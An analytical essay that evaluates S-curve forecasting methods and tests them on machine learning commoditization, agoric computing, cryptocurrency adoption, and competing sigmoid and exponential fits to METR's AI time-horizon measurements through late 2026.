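Early data determine r and the product L·e^(−r·t₀), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ separately. Multiplying the ceiling by ten and moving the midpoint later by ln(10)/r (4.6 years here) leaves the product unchanged.

With perfectly accurate data, a forecaster who knew that the curve was logistic could still recover the ceiling from tiny deviations from exponential growth. *Sigmoids behaving badly*, which cites Goldenberg's post as an example of forecasting with S-curves, shows that even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling for some other curves. If a constraint has no effect until growth reaches half the ceiling, curves with very different ceilings are identical up to that point. The paper makes a similar point about Rogers's groups of adopters. Early data come only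 from innovators and early adopters, so they contain no information about how the majority will respond if it behaves differently. In one of the paper's simulations, two epidemics in populations with very different immunity and incubation periods produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Goldenberg's first diffusion pattern is therefore a reason to distrust any curve fitted to data from a technology's first users.

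Fitted curves also tend to err in one direction, usually placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. A study published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, after a total of about 14 million infections. The true total had passed ten times that by the time *Sigmoids behaving badly* appeared.

Modis, an S-curve enthusiast, warns that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable answer. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Forecasts become usefully accurate only after the technology has completed about half its growth. Modis estimates that if the data cover that half and each point is accurate to about 10%, the forecast ceiling should be within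 20% of the truth 95% of the time.

Earlier in the curve, knowledge from outside the series helps. *Sigmoids behaving badly* reports a test with five noisy points taken before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate also had to be estimated, and 1.04 when it was known. Any single trial would be much less certain than these averages, but the test supports Goldenberg's advice to find out what drives the growth and what limits it, as Amazon did with its customer surveys.

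### What a large sample of past curves adds

The most thorough attempt to correct these errors is Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). Wagenvoort finds that standard methods can underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30% of the curve. But these methods estimate the growth rate and the noise roughly correctly, and Wagenvoort uses those estimates to correct the ceiling. Wagenvoort generates artificial data from a curve with a known ceiling, fits the data in the usual way, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the original estimate to compensate. With this correction, data on electric vehicles and solar power point to continued strong growth.

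Wagenvoort also assembled 120 historical growth trajectories, some of them centuries old. Their curves are systematically asymmetric, so the logistic rule that the inflection point comes at half the ceiling is unreliable for technologies. A more flexible curve, with the same degree of asymmetry for every technology, explained nearly 95% of the variance in data not used to fit it. Wagenvoort then made Bayesian forecasts that start from these past patterns and adjust as data on a new technology come in. Each forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the actual outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges about as often as they should.

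This is much better evidence for S-curves than the agreement among Goldenberg's five researchers, because it applies one method to many technologies and checks the forecasts against what happened. But the forecast ranges can be very wide. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90% range runs from 13 to 470. The range for wind is far narrower, from 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

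The sample has the same gap as the older research. When cleaning the data, Wagenvoort kept only technologies whose records covered a complete S-curve, and removed the years in which a technology was dying out. That makes sense for studying the shape of the curve, but the forecasts are then based only on technologies that completed it. The chance that a young technology will do so has to be estimated from other evidence.

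## The model tested on machine learning, cryptocurrency and market-based computing

The boldest forecast in *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* is that machine learning "will eventually be commoditized and become a utility". Goldenberg didn't say when this would happen, so nobody can refute it by saying it hasn't happened yet. He may have made the forecast in 2019 or when he revised the post around the turn of 2021.

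### Machine learning as a utility

For the forecast to come true, companies must charge for machine learning by usage, as utilities do for electricity, and buyers must come to see competing versions as interchangeable, so that no seller can charge much more than the rest.

Charging by use is now normal. AI companies charge businesses for each token (a short piece of text) that a model reads or writes, though many individuals pay a monthly subscription instead. Goldenberg deserves only a little credit for this part of the forecast, because cloud companies already charged by use for machine translation and image recognition before 2019.

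Prices for a given level of performance have also fallen since then, but that does not show that the products are interchangeable. Even a company with no competitors may cut its price when its costs fall, because it can then sell more. A better test would be whether buyers still pay extra for one company's model when an equally good one costs less. If coding agents were a commodity, a company that charged twice as much per task as a rival with an equally good agent would have to cut its price or lose most of its customers. Rising revenue would not settle the question, since a company can sell far more while earning less on each sale. Profit margins on models that rivals have already matched would be better evidence.

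The forecast fits older capabilities better than the newest ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so their customers can choose on price and speed. A law firm that needs only what the best models could do last year can buy something close to a commodity, but a firm that needs the best model available has only a few sellers. Similarly, in 1988 the same disk drive was a commodity to some buyers and not to others. So the forecast was right about sale by use and partly right about interchangeability. Whether the rest follows depends on how long the best models keep improving in ways that buyers will pay for.

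### Programs that buy from one another

In February 2019 Goldenberg answered a LessWrong question about why agoric computing had never become popular. In agoric computing, which Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, programs buy resources from one another in markets. The owner of storage charges the programs that use it, those programs pass the cost on to the programs they serve, and the end user pays for everything. Goldenberg later told a commenter that S-curves had helped him understand and predict the answer to a LessWrong question, very probably this one.

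He argued that a technology can become a utility only once people understand it well enough for its basic design to stop changing. Otherwise each change breaks the products of everyone who relies on it. He thought storage had basically reached this point and that computing time would be next, through "serverless" services, which run a customer's code on demand and charge for fractions of a second. After that, he expected common functions such as user logins to become commodities and web applications to have an essentially agoric design.

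The storage step described the present more than the future, since cloud companies already sold storage by the gigabyte. Computing time has moved in the direction he expected. Serverless services are common but not the standard he predicted, because many companies still rent whole virtual machines or manage their own servers. Businesses can buy login systems, often priced per active user, but they could before 2019 too. Changing suppliers usually means rewriting code and moving user accounts, so these systems are still closer to competing products than to commodities.

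The last step is the weakest. In agoric computing, prices guide what programs do, whereas in cloud computing they mostly produce a bill for a human customer. Another participant in the discussion made this point about Amazon's cloud services, with a partial exception for spare servers whose price varies with demand. All of Goldenberg's commodities could therefore arrive without agoric computing.

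Other participants named different constraints. One thought that the system would save computing resources, which are cheap, but use up programmer time, which is expensive. Another pointed to security, since a program that spends money needs much more protection than most existing software has. The person who asked the question suspected that markets gave programs bad incentives. If only one program holds some useful data, it can overcharge for access, and other programs will waste storage on their own copies.

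If programmer time was the main constraint, the prospects have changed for a reason Goldenberg did not mention. One participant doubted that programs could find and use unfamiliar data and algorithms online without an AI equivalent to a human programmer. AI models now do a lot of programming, so this objection is much weaker than in 2019, but the incentive problem remains.

### Cryptocurrency and weak evidence

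Goldenberg used cryptocurrency only as an example of a technology whose long stall is weak evidence against it, and did not predict that it would succeed.

In the Federal Reserve's annual survey of US households, the share of adults who had held or used cryptocurrency in the previous year fell from 12% in 2021 to 7% in 2023. Most of them held it as an investment, and few used it to pay for things. By these figures, cryptocurrency is still a niche currency, though a fairly widely held investment.

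This is almost no evidence about whether Goldenberg was right. A forecaster could have followed his advice to treat the stall as weak evidence, lowering cryptocurrency's chance of wide adoption only from 10% to 8%, and still have expected it to fail. Testing the claim would require collecting many technologies that stalled early and comparing their success rate with that of technologies in general.

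The claim is also weaker now than when he made it, because the stall has lasted longer. Bitcoin was ten years old in early 2019 and is almost eighteen now.

### Two S-curves fitted to AI progress

Goldenberg did not apply his curves to AI models' capabilities, but other people have done something similar with METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

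Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned whether the data supported an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve fitted well and had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had found that a sigmoid would have its inflection point only far in the future.

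Part of the disagreement comes from how each group measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. For their single sigmoid, Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. A ten-minute error on a model with a two-hour horizon then counts a hundred times as much as a one-minute error on GPT-4, even though the GPT-4 error is proportionally larger. The last few models therefore largely determine where the curve bends. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to compare the fit of curves estimated in such different ways.

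Their second model is closer to Goldenberg's overlapping S-curves. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning components each follow a sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Growth could therefore have looked exponential up to early 2026 because reasoning sped up as base models leveled off.

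Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler product of k sigmoids, with their inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α is at least 2. Before any factor bends, f grows roughly like e^(kx), because the growth rates of the factors add up. As each factor bends, it stops contributing to growth. Once the last one has bent, f is between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling, so little growth is left.

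The table works this out for two sigmoids that bend at times 4 and 8.

| Time | Share of the final level | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.35 |
| 4 (first bend) | 0.9% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.69 |
| 8 (second bend) | 49% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 98% | 38 |

Growth continues well past the first bend, but the doubling time lengthens throughout. This is true of any product of staggered sigmoids, because each factor adds 1 − σ(x − iα) to the growth rate, and that amount falls as x increases. Such a product can therefore hide a slowdown for a long time, but its percentage growth cannot speed up. The fitted model allows percentage growth to speed up because the "1 +" in its formula lets a new technology start with no effect and then add to growth.

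Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They say they are not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They think the data alone cannot show whether growth will stay exponential, and that people who know the field have to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

### What happened after the fit

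The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so a logistic curve that reaches half its ceiling that June should level off at roughly three or four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. METR had measured it by mid-January, before the sigmoid paper appeared, but the paper's data ended just before that model. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

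In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. The table compares these figures with what earlier forecasts implied. The first two rows are rough calculations from the one-hour horizon of March 2025.

| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
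| Single sigmoid that bends in June 2025 | 3 to 4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | About 7 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Measured by METR in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The sigmoid did worst, but the seven-month exponential was also much too low. Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast slightly because recent growth might have been faster. In March she called her forecasts much too conservative, but this forecast looks quite good now.

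The model with two sigmoids is harder to judge. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then began to level off. After the reasoning curve's bend in June 2026, reasoning could at most double the total horizon, and so could the base curve, which had already passed its own bend. The seven-month trend implies a horizon of about four and a half hours that June, so the model's ceiling should be below four times that, or 18 hours, and probably far below. Measured horizons have passed that too. The model's defenders could add a third sigmoid for some later breakthrough, but this would be justified only if they could identify the breakthrough without looking at the curve.

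A change in the feedback itself could also make growth pick up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with AI research. In the logistic equation, this would raise the growth rate r, whereas breaking a constraint raises the ceiling L. Goldenberg's verbal model allows for stronger feedback, but he discusses only broken constraints as a reason for growth to pick up again.

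### How far to trust the measurements

A test that is too easy can also make progress appear to level off. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes, so they could not reliably distinguish between models that completed nearly all of them. METR's November results use new, harder tasks, which makes a false plateau less likely but also makes the 27-hour figure less comparable with earlier ones.

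The pace of growth seems better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled workers did the harder tasks, a pattern that might change the doubling time.

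Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take thirty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes on the scale is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two researchers do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. Their finding can't easily explain the recent speed-up, since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

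More seriously, these horizons track one property, and Goldenberg's evolution curves differ from property to property. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

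Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar objection using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. Messy, everyday research work may therefore not follow METR's curve.

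### Guessing when the trend will bend

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten compares the Wharton team's fit to older forecasts that predicted a leveling off too soon. Forecasters kept predicting that yearly solar installations would level off, but installations continued to grow. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off earlier than they did. Alexander's example of a technology trend that did level off is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. He thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this because they would have understood what was driving the records.

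His rule for people without that understanding, that a trend should last about as long again as it already has, also gives the odds for other periods. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T / (T + t)

AI's scaling era has lasted seven years, so under the rule it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more. The remaining 22% is his chance of an earlier end. Under the same rule, the trend had about a 90% chance of surviving from the sigmoid paper's publication to December 2026, so its survival is only weak evidence for the rule.

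The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander explains the rule using the time since a trend last changed shape, and AI progress changed shape when it sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterward. If the count restarts in early 2024, the rule gives about a 40% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further speed-up, because the rule doesn't indicate which way a trend will change.

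The same post makes the kind of forecast Goldenberg recommends, because it names a constraint. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Developers have been devoting a rising share of their computing power to it, and that share can't rise forever. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of that computing power. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.
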